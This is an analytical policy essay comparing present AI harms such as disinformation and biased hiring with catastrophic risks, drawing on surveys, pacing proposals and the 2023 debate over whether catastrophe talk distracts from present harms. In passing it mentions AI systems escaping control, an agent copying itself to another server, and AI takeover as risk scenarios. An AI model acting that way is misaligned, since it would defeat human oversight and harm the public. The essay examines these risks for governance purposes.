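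America's AI Action Plan cited free speech and neutrality, arguing that government policy should not interfere with free expression and that federal agencies should buy AI that "objectively reflects truth rather than social engineering agendas". An executive order issued the same day required language models bought by federal agencies to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order gave the example of an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures.

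The free-speech argument has some force, because an agency that advises developers on reducing misinformation must have a view on which claims are false, and a company that hopes for government contracts has a reason to adopt that view. The argument is weakened by the fact that NIST's framework was voluntary, and it is much weaker for a cloned voice telling voters to stay at home, since officials can establish that a recording is fake without judging anyone's opinions. The neutrality rule has a similar problem, because someone in government must decide which answers about abortion or immigration are neutral.

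When American officials write about biased AI, they now usually mean a political slant in a chatbot's answers. That is a legitimate worry, but a politically neutral model can still rank older applicants last. In April 2025 another executive order told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact, under which unequal results can count as discrimination without proof of intent. The four-fifths rule is a test for disparate impact, so federal officials now have less reason to examine a hiring screen that fails it.

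The federal government has kept working on security risks. In June 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has since arranged to test models from several leading companies before release. Under a June 2026 order, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency lead this work, and that NIST is only consulted. The lead agencies are unlikely to test how models behave when used in hiring.

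American participation in the shared reviews has also shrunk. An official from the Department of Commerce sat on the advisory panel for the 2024 and 2025 editions of the Safety Report. The United States is not among the countries named in the 2026 edition, and *TIME* reported in February 2026 that the country had withheld its support.

### Proposals to pace frontier AI

By the autumn of 2026 the debate had moved from what to study to how fast to develop AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September and set out possible legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under it, frontier developers would have to assess their risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block training it considered too risky. A company with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using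 it to help build the next one. Amodei does not support a general pause.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

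As outlined, neither plan contains a measure aimed specifically at disinformation or inequality. Both respond to the rapid growth of general capability and aim to prevent loss of control. Amodei's mandatory risk assessments could cover either harm, but only if the law required companies to assess it.

Perplexity, the measure OpenAI suggested, could not detect either harm. It measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Persuasion training made the small Llama model as persuasive as GPT-4o by selecting its most persuasive replies, which would hardly have changed how well the underlying model predicts text. Post-training also gave Granite 4 a bias against older applicants that the base model did not have. In December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring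 model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He was writing about capability, but his objection applies even more strongly to harms that depend on how a company tunes and deploys a model.

Slowing frontier AI development might still reduce both harms a little by giving platforms more time to learn to recognise swarms of false accounts, and schools and employers more time to adapt. But ninety days is short compared with the three and a half years over which young Americans' employment in jobs exposed to AI has fallen behind.

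The rules could narrow or widen the AI divide. If the leading companies slow down and others do not, the others can catch up, and a clinic that relies on free models will be less far behind those using the best ones. But if only a few rich companies can afford the assessments, the rules will protect their lead. Axios (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

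Much would depend on how legislators define the risks that companies must assess and that would justify blocking a training run. If Congress adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, a model could pass every assessment even if it persuaded voters of falsehoods and ranked the same job applicants last at every firm.

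## How rankings compare frequent harms with rare catastrophes

When legislators define catastrophic risk in a way that excludes biased hiring, they rank one harm below another without showing how they compared the two. Several groups of experts have tried to make such comparisons openly. This is hard because disinformation and inequality already affect many people, most of them mildly, while the worst catastrophes have never happened and could affect everyone.

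### The expected-harm calculation

Rankings usually compare harms by calculating expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by how badly it would hurt each person and by the number of people affected. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations. If each error costs $500,000 in liability claims, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation.

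A frequent harm and a rare one can be compared by their expected harm, measured here in months of lost pay. If a biased screening tool is certain to cost 10 million people a month's pay each, its expected harm is 10 million months of pay. If a large cyberattack would cost 1 billion people a month's pay each but has only a 1% chance of happening, its expected harm is also 10 million months of pay (0.01 × 1 billion). The two rank equally under these assumptions, and small changes to them would put one or the other first.

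| Assumptions | Screening tool (million units) | Cyberattack (million units) | Larger harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of attack | 10 | 10 | Equal |
| 0.1% chance | 10 | 1 | Screening tool |
| 10% chance | 10 | 100 | Cyberattack |
| 1.5% chance | 10 | 15 | Cyberattack |
| 1.5% chance, and the tool's victims count double | 20 | 15 | Screening tool |

Nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance of an unprecedented event from a 0.1% chance, so the probability alone can produce any order. The last row adds a moral judgement. A month's pay matters more to someone with no savings, and one might therefore give double weight to harm to the worst-off. (The cyberattack would hit poor people too. If one in ten of its victims counted double, its total would be 16.5 million, still less than 20 million.)

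The basic calculation treats reversible and irreversible losses alike. An employer can repay an applicant's lost wages, but nobody can compensate the victims of human extinction or the people who would have lived afterwards. This is a reason to rank some catastrophes higher than their expected harm suggests. Accounting for the length of the period can also raise the ranking of a frequent harm. If the 1% is the chance of an attack within five years, and the screening tool does the same damage every year, the tool's total harm over that period is five times its annual harm.

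Averaging also hides disagreement about the probability. Suppose four experts put the chance of the attack at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Their average is about 2.8%, but nine-tenths of that comes from the highest estimate, and without it the average would be about 0.4%.

A list of separate totals also misses interactions between harms. Suppose that widespread disinformation made people ignore genuine security warnings, and that this raised the chance of the attack from 1% to 1.5%. The increase would add 5 million units of expected harm, and a fair ranking would include them in disinformation's total.

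### Sorting risks by the response they need

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, rates risks in words, without numerical scores. It covers five areas of risk, excluding military uses, and bases its ratings on safety tests of models, incident records and expert judgement. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and the project's three leaders came from two Chinese institutions and the University of Cambridge.

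| Risk area | Evidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Many incidents, rising fast | Substantial harm already |
| Information integrity | False content keeps spreading and is hard to detect | Substantial harm already, reaching more people |
| Critical systems | More high-risk uses, with more chances of failure | Growing harm, potentially significant |
| Social cognition and structure | Effects on jobs, education and thinking still emerging | Limited so far, but accumulating |
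| Catastrophic and existential | Mostly capability tests and expert judgement | First harms emerging, potentially severe |

The first three areas are the most pressing in this assessment. They include disinformation, while inequality belongs to the fourth.

This order partly reflects the kind of evidence available. An OECD monitor collected about 2,700 media reports of AI incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The World Internet Conference warns that more reports do not necessarily mean more incidents. Incident records also tend to miss inequality, because it rarely produces an incident. Newspapers could report the fake video of Catherine Connolly leaving Ireland's presidential race because it had a date and a victim, but they have no event to report when thousands of firms each hire one graduate fewer. Incident counts will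 therefore make disinformation look more urgent than inequality, whatever the true size of each.

The World Internet Conference then asks two questions about each situation. The first is how urgent it is, given the harm already occurring, how fast it spreads and how much time remains to intervene. The second is how far the consequences could reach, how long they could last and whether anyone could reverse them. The answers lead to four kinds of response:

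- **Urgent but fairly local:** act quickly to contain the harm, warn people and help the victims.
- **Slow but wide:** monitor the effects for years, and adjust training, teaching and support for people changing jobs.
- **Urgent, wide and hard to reverse:** test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set limits in advance, and keep the ability to take over, roll back or shut down the system.
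- **Less urgent, local and easy to correct:** rely on routine checks and periodic review.

The same harm can call for different responses at different times. The Connolly video needed quick removal, but a gradual loss of trust in all video needs years of monitoring. A biased hiring tool used by one firm might need only routine checks until hundreds of firms buy it.

These rules let officials protect against a catastrophe and an everyday harm without first agreeing which is larger. But they set no thresholds, so two officials could put the same risk in different groups. They also include no method for dividing a budget between the groups. Monitoring can also become an excuse for delay, which is a particular danger for inequality because a graduate who cannot find a first job is already losing income.

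### What 272 experts expected

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts for numbers. They recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters.

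For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies take no further measures against AI risks, while in "pragmatic mitigations" they take cost-effective ones.

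Under business as usual, these five risks had the highest average severity on the five-point scale:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The averages are so close that the order within this group means little. The fifth entry is misinformation, although MIT Sloan's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), describes it as "sophisticated false information", which sounds deliberate. The experts saw a definition about AI systems that "inadvertently" produce or spread falsehoods. Deliberate disinformation was in another category, with surveillance and propaganda, and that category did not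 make the top five for severity.

Disinformation ranked higher when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. It came third, chosen by 22.1%, after weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and power centralisation (23.5%). "Loss of consensus reality", in which personalised falsehoods leave people without a shared picture of the world, came fourth at 21.6%. Many people would count that as part of the same problem. Between 22.1% and 43.7% of the experts chose at least one of the two, depending on how many chose both, so a combined category might have come first.

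Inequality is also split across four categories. Power centralisation, ranked fourth for severity, includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. "Inequality and unemployment" is a separate category outside the top five. The other two cover discrimination and systems that work worse for some groups.

Inequality looks more serious once precautions are taken into account. With pragmatic mitigations, the experts still saw an 11% chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment, compared with 12% from weapons and cyberattacks, 9% from AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, and 7% from the AI race. Gaps of two or three points are too small to support a firm ranking, but the experts evidently thought that pragmatic measures would do more against a race between developers than against inequality. One of them wrote, "Inequality is deeply entrenched in economic and social systems."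 The experts may have had different measures in mind, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigation scenario short.

### What the severity scale does to the results

An average score on a five-point severity scale can obscure the risk of a catastrophe, because it treats the levels as evenly spaced when each step up means a much larger loss. Suppose one risk is certain to cause a "severe" loss of $1 billion (level 4). Another has an 80% chance of a "substantial" loss of $10 million (level 3) and a 20% chance of a catastrophic loss of $1 trillion (level 5). The second risk has a lower average severity, 3.4 rather than 4, but its expected loss is about $200 billion, 200 times that of the first. This helps to explain how false information could score almost as high as weapons despite having little more than half their chance of catastrophe.

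The scale also has to equate very different harms, of which it covers ten kinds. In the column for democratic norms, "election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns" counts as minor. In the column for harmful content, nationwide disinformation with social unrest is severe, and a global breakdown of truth and trust is catastrophic. "Clear to systemic discrimination" is also minor, and discrimination becomes severe only when it reaches systemic oppression or conditions like apartheid. But the experts could consider financial losses instead. One expert estimated that unintentional bias in hiring, insurance and loans costs more than $2 billion a year, which is a severe loss on the same scale.

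According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, experts were told to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several kinds of harm. This pushes ratings up, especially for broad risks such as inequality. One percentage point of American national income is more than $200 billion. If that much income moved from workers to shareholders, an expert who counted only the workers' losses could call it a catastrophe, while one who subtracted the shareholders' gains might see no overall loss. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and that people may find it easier to imagine a security disaster than a gradual social change.

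The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance over five years as intolerable and require action. But these figures are averages of personal beliefs, so they are less reliable than the failure rates for dams or aircraft that would justify such a response. The people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may also be more worried than other experts, and specialists have tended to give higher probabilities of disaster than forecasters with a record of accuracy.

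MIT Sloan points out that the 18 figures can't be added up either, because the risks overlap. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 10% if they always occurred together and 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if they were independent.

The panel is also a weak guide to inequality between countries because nearly four-fifths of the experts who reported their region were in North America or Europe. Two were in Africa and three were in Latin America and the Caribbean.

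### Surveys of what people worry about

For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, more than 1,300 experts and leaders rated the severity of global risks of every kind, from war to pollution. Misinformation and disinformation, treated as a single item, ranked second for the next two years and fourth for the next ten. Inequality ranked seventh over both periods. Harmful outcomes of AI ranked 30th for the next two years but fifth for the next ten.

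Both harms rank well above AI in the short term, but the items aren't comparable with those in the MIT study, because most inequality and much disinformation have nothing to do with AI. Combining misinformation with disinformation also probably raises that item's rank, just as splitting them lowered it among the AI specialists.

A perception survey is good evidence of what influential people fear, which helps predict where money and attention will go, but it is poor evidence of how large a harm will be, because respondents follow the news and one another. In January 2024, the Forum's respondents also ranked misinformation and disinformation first for the following two years, yet AI fakes affected that year's elections far less than many had feared. The MIT study also measures perceptions, but its experts gave probabilities of outcomes with fixed definitions and a deadline, so at least the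 forecasts of deaths and financial losses can be checked in 2030.

### When ordinary harms add up to a catastrophe

All these rankings list ordinary harms and catastrophes as separate items. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that this is a mistake because ordinary harms can lead to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. People usually imagine a decisive version, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster. In the accumulative version, many smaller harms weaken institutions until a shock they would once have survived brings them down. She compares this to climate change, where no single emission matters much but the total does.

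Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes a similar case from the University of Oxford. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales argues only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, and he considers the bad scenarios without weighing them against AI's benefits. Together, the two arguments have four steps:

1. AI causes several harms at the same time, such as disinformation, job losses and cyberattacks.
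2. Some of these harms reduce society's ability to deal with problems.
3. The remaining harms then do more damage, which weakens society further.
4. Eventually the damage becomes permanent.

The first step has the best support, although the size of each harm is disputed and researchers have not yet measured a lasting effect of AI-generated fakes on public trust.

For the second step, Bales describes four mechanisms. Rising inequality shuts ambitious people out of the elite, and they can lead a revolt of those who have fallen behind. Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and patience. Rich people can buy private hospital care and live in gated communities, which gives them less reason to fix problems outside them. False content makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is.

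The evidence for these mechanisms comes mostly from before modern AI. Bales relies on historical work linking inequality to unrest, and on Covid, which at its peak left British hospitals with little spare capacity. In a 2020 experiment, Sahil Loomba and colleagues showed people in Britain and the United States false claims about Covid vaccines, and the share who said they would definitely get vaccinated fell by about six percentage points. A drop of that size would make an emergency harder to handle, though the experiment measured only people's intentions straight after they saw the claims. The link between inequality and revolt is weaker, since inequality has grown for decades in several rich countries without a revolt.

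For the third step, Kasirzadeh draws on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. When one power station fails, the extra load can knock out others, and automated trading can spread a small error through a market. No one can measure trust in a government the way engineers measure the load on a power line. Interactions can also reduce harm, and Bales accepts that a dramatic accident might lead to strict regulation that prevents other damage. Nobody knows whether the harmful or the helpful interactions would be stronger.

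The fourth step is the most speculative. Kasirzadeh illustrates it with a story set in 2040, when automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 and deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible. AI-driven cyberattacks then cut the power on three continents. Markets crash, people cannot organise a response because they no longer believe anyone, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Cyberattacks, already one of the main concerns of frontier AI policy, start the catastrophe in this story, and the ordinary harms of disinformation and inequality make it impossible to recover from.

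One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid disrupted economies everywhere. The example supports her point about how fast trouble spreads, but it is weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because those economies recovered.

Bales describes how an existential catastrophe could happen without a sudden collapse. In one scenario, unequal access to AI lets a few governments or companies gather wealth and power, surveillance protects them, and disinformation prevents everyone else from organising. If this lasted indefinitely, it would be an existential catastrophe in his sense even if everyone survived. Inequality has its most direct role in this scenario, because the unequal distribution of power is itself the catastrophe. In another, competition pushes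 people to hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until they can't take them back. He adds that a deliberate takeover by AI would be easier in a society that was already in crisis.

The main objection to both arguments is that they are too loose to guide decisions. Almost any harm that lowers trust or incomes could be a first step towards collapse, and neither philosopher estimates how likely the whole chain is or where the point of no return lies. Kasirzadeh answers that the world is this complicated, so regulators should look for early warning signs and test the idea with simulations. This is a sensible research plan, but it doesn't help anyone who has to rank risks now. The arguments establish that a list of separate totals can undercount ordinary harms, but not by how much. Nobody has measured how much these harms raise the chance of a catastrophe, which in the earlier example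 was the half a percentage point that disinformation added to the chance of a cyberattack.

Kasirzadeh would therefore have a central body control the development of the most advanced AI, much as international agreements limit nuclear weapons. Separate regulators would track the slower harms in their own fields and share their findings, as financial supervisors do when they look for weaknesses that could bring down several banks at once. These regulators could also start to test the argument, for instance by checking whether regions with more AI-driven job losses or more exposure to false content cope worse with the next epidemic or long power cut.

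## Whether attention to catastrophe draws effort from present harms

Kasirzadeh's plan would need money, experts and political attention both for controlling the most advanced AI and for tracking slower harms. Many critics of frontier AI policy think work on catastrophe already diverts these from addressing the harms AI is causing now. This criticism spread in 2023, after leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

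### What the critics said in 2023

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a response to that statement, argues that other AI risks are as important as extinction and much more urgent. It also argues that people will be able to do damage with AI well before a rogue system could. In Noema, a group of AI researchers warned that talk of extinction could distract regulators from disinformation, mass surveillance and the economic effects of AI.

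A week before the Bletchley summit, several experts on a panel at the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, complained that the summit's agenda was too narrow, according to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge said that AI could create new monopolies and that who benefits from it was not on the agenda. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a company known for its image generators, objected to the focus on "a small basket of speculative risks". Most of the civil society groups in London for the summit were not invited to Bletchley Park and met at the British Library instead, according to CSIS.

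AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, criticised the summit afterwards. In *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, its head of tech research, Oliver Marsh, argued that attention brings power, that catastrophes make good news stories, and that the organisations studying them often have ties to rich technology companies. He wanted governments to counterbalance those interests by attending to people with little power, such as those wrongly refused welfare by an automated system. Michelle Donelan, the British minister responsible, had defended the summit's narrow scope by saying that no other international forum had worked in depth on frontier AI alone.

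Some researchers on catastrophic risk also worried that attention to it would draw effort from present harms. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) welcomed the agreement but insisted that a focus on frontier AI "must not detract from the crucial work" on concrete harms.

The critics made three claims that need different evidence. They said that talk of catastrophe makes the public worry less about present harms, that it moves money and staff away from those harms, and that it serves the companies that governments would otherwise regulate.

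### Whether people worry less about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how narratives about existential risk affect public concern in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. One group read five news headlines, with opening paragraphs, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not tone. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

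The table shows how the headlines about existential threats changed the ratings.

| Rating | February 2024 (3,000 Americans) | May 2024 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | June 2024 (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, unclear |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36, unclear | +0.07, unclear |
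| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, unclear |

"Unclear" means the change could easily be due to chance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May, which just missed the usual standard for a reliable result and was not reproduced in the larger June experiment. The June statistics imply a range from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so any distraction was small. Participants in all groups thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

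Reading about extinction therefore doesn't seem to make people worry less about other harms. But newspapers have limited space, and an editor who runs a story on extinction may drop one on biased hiring. Comparing readers of extinction stories with people who read nothing doesn't measure the effect of losing the other story. Participants also didn't have to choose between harms, since they could give every one a nine.

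Governments have to choose which harms to work on because ministers have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts that the experiments are evidence against the idea that attention to catastrophe distracts individuals from present harms, but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulation an open question. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

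Polling from 2026 also suggests that people can worry about both. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about eight in ten American adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

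YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026 the share concerned about this outcome rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but hardly moved among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Worries about nearer harms grew as well. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in October that found sharp rises in the shares expecting AI to harm the environment and schools, especially among young adults. A general turn against AI could explain all these increases, so they don't show that one worry causes another, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that worry about extinction displaces worry about other harms.

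Fears about jobs remain the most common, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports a Chapman University survey in which Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of cyberterrorism or climate change. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Human misuse includes both fake videos and engineered viruses, so we can't tell from this answer whether people would put disinformation ahead of catastrophe.

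Survey results also depend on how questions are worded. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that many people choose a neutral answer when one is offered. In all five, negative views of AI still outnumbered positive ones.

### Whether money and staff have moved

The available figures are too fragmentary to show whether work on catastrophe has taken money or staff from work on present harms. To find out, someone would have to sort grants, jobs and government budgets by type of harm, follow them for years, and estimate what each field would have received otherwise.

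Marsh compares the €113 million that technology companies spent lobbying the EU in one year with the roughly €2 million a year that one of the main funds for European civil society groups spends on AI advocacy. The comparison shows how much more companies can spend than their critics, but it isn't evidence that attention has shifted towards catastrophe, because companies lobby about many things, including the rules on bias and privacy.

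The few available grant figures show no sudden loss of funding for work on present harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, an American group that campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations plan grants many months ahead, so these decisions may have come too early to reflect the new interest in extinction risk.

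The critics' best evidence comes from Britain. In 2023 the government put £100 million into a taskforce that concentrated on risks to public safety and global security. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promised that the institute that grew out of it would also study "social harms like bias and misinformation". Two years later a new government removed bias from the institute's agenda but kept persuasion. But nobody has shown that the money once meant for bias went to research on catastrophe.

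Focusing less on extinction would not necessarily help reduce inequality either. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a House of Lords committee found fears about human extinction exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers. The committee listed cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation among the near-term security risks. The article objects that neither side of the debate has thought properly about the global South, and gives the example of Kenya, where misinformation was already doing damage before modern chatbots.

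Governments have often addressed present and catastrophic harms together. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as biological weapons, but it was much more specific about biology and set a lower computing threshold for reporting models trained mainly on biological sequences. California introduced rules on automated hiring and a law on catastrophic risk within about three months of each other. The EU postponed its rules for hiring systems, but did not cite catastrophic risk as the reason.

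Present harms now get less attention in Washington because of the Trump administration's views on free speech and neutrality, which have little to do with extinction. Trump has also resisted calls to slow AI down.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Warnings that AI might one day end humanity imply that it is extraordinarily powerful, which is good advertising for the companies that sell it. A commentary in The Wire Science argued that calling attention to a hypothetical threat demands far less sacrifice from a company than dealing with harms it is already causing. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender called the voluntary promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 "toothless" and accused corporate labs of misdirecting regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Some critics also suspect that large companies want expensive safety rules because smaller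 rivals could not afford to follow them.

The big developers' record on legislation counts against the suspicion that they warn about catastrophe to obtain rules that would shut out competitors. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models guard against mass casualties and would have let the state sue them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, although it was a good chance to obtain such rules. Anthropic eventually judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it.

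Their opposition fits the charge of cheap talk much better, since a company can gain publicity from a dire warning and still fight any law based on it. The calls for a slowdown by company leaders in 2026 are harder to explain as cheap talk, because a real slowdown would cost them revenue, though less if it bound every competitor and froze the current ranking.

Companies can also benefit from the distraction argument. Stability AI and Meta both released models for anyone to download, which strict rules on frontier models might have restricted. In 2023, executives at both companies, Brooks of Stability AI and Nick Clegg of Meta, complained that speculative risks were crowding out nearer ones.

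A company's motives don't show whether a risk is real, but they are a good reason to want evidence from people with no stake in the company. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted independent safety standards even if these slowed development.

### Why some risks can't wait for proof

A 2023 *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Timing also matters, because a regulator can correct a biased hiring tool after a year of bad results, but losing control of a very capable system might leave no chance to learn from the mistake.

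This is a good reason to start work on catastrophe early. It doesn't determine how much of the budget that work should get, and without some limit it would justify spending on any disaster anyone can imagine. It also applies to some slower harms. If a generation of graduates never gets first jobs, or voters stop believing any recording, later regulation may not undo the damage.

Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests a way to put limits on claims about catastrophic AI risk. The US government has for years made insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. The estimates would be rough, but officials could see the assumptions behind them and compare the estimates with the cost of prevention. The government could price large-scale discrimination in the same way, and it would have better data for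 doing so.

### Remedies that work for both

Work on catastrophe and work on present harms compete less for resources if the same measures reduce both. An essay in TIME points out that independent audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could later catch AI systems that evade human control. Both kinds of audit need access to the model, experts who do not work for the developer, and an authority that can order changes. Once a government has secured access to test a model's biological knowledge, it can at little extra cost also test how the model ranks job applicants with different names.

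Governments still have to ask for the second test. Marsh saw this problem in 2023. He welcomed the agreement to let governments test models before release, but feared that a narrow idea of safety would waste it. Some of the work can't be shared, because access to a model doesn't provide the hiring records an auditor needs to compare decisions across firms.

Incident reports can help address both catastrophic risks and present harms when someone notices the harm. The same office could take reports of an agent copying itself to another server and of a chatbot giving voters the wrong polling day. Most gradual losses of income or trust would go unreported.

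Liability, the legal duty to pay for damage, has the opposite weakness. It works best for harms of moderate size with identifiable victims, such as rejected applicants who can show that a tool discriminated against them. A company that expects to pay has a reason to test its model first. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, so the threat of a lawsuit deters less there unless the law also requires insurance or punishes dangerous conduct before anyone is hurt.

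Research on present harms and research on catastrophe also overlap if present harms make a catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes this link between the two fields, but neither its mechanisms nor those in the later work on accumulative risk have been quantified.

### The complaint in the other direction

People who fear catastrophe sometimes make the opposite accusation, that broad agendas take attention from the few risks that could kill everyone. The forum post *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues* collects arguments from both sides, including the reply that laws already address present harms but few address extinction-level threats. It also concedes that people have limited attention to give to AI.

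The point about laws was stronger in 2023, before the EU and California had rules for severe risks. It also assumes that laws on paper protect people in practice, but they don't protect applicants who don't know that a model ranked them.

The worry that a broad agenda dilutes attention to severe risks has some support in the history of the summits, where discussion of those risks shrank as the agenda grew. The United Nations Panel, with its wide mandate and little time, could hardly cover each subject in depth. But the evidence that breadth has taken money from catastrophe research is no stronger than the evidence that attention to catastrophe has taken money from work on present harms. Both complaints are more convincing about fixed resources, such as the time at a two-day summit or one institute's staff, than about research as a whole, which can grow.

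### Resilience as a way out

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think the quarrel has left a better position with few supporters. They sort views by whether people take AI's power to transform society seriously, and whether they take seriously the human and organisational obstacles that slow its effects. Many company heads, and some of the industry's harshest critics, think mainly about the technology and expect it to overcome the obstacles. Others see the obstacles clearly but treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and mostly try to limit the use of AI.

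Kapoor and colleagues accept both that AI is powerful and that it faces obstacles. Two of them set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but not to transform society faster than people and organisations can change, so they want to reform institutions. In medicine, for example, they would ask how to make clinical trials faster, while others only note that trials are slow.

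They also call resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Because they expect very capable models to remain widely available, they don't think aligning models or keeping them out of the wrong hands will be enough. An election office that can confirm within minutes who is on the ballot helps counter a fake announcement that a candidate has withdrawn, whichever model produced it. A hospital that can run on paper for a week will cope better with a cyberattack, whether a criminal or an escaped AI system launched it.

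Resilience may not stay neglected for long. The OpenAI Foundation announces in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it is finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls resilience. The money may pay for good work, but because the foundation controls OpenAI, recipients will find it harder to be seen as independent by anyone who suspects that companies steer the debate.

Officials would also need to know whether the spending works. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of how vulnerable a country is to AI-related risks, how well it copes and how well it adapts. For disinformation, these might include how quickly an election office answers a false rumour and how many voters see and believe the answer. Such measures would at least show whether a programme had failed.

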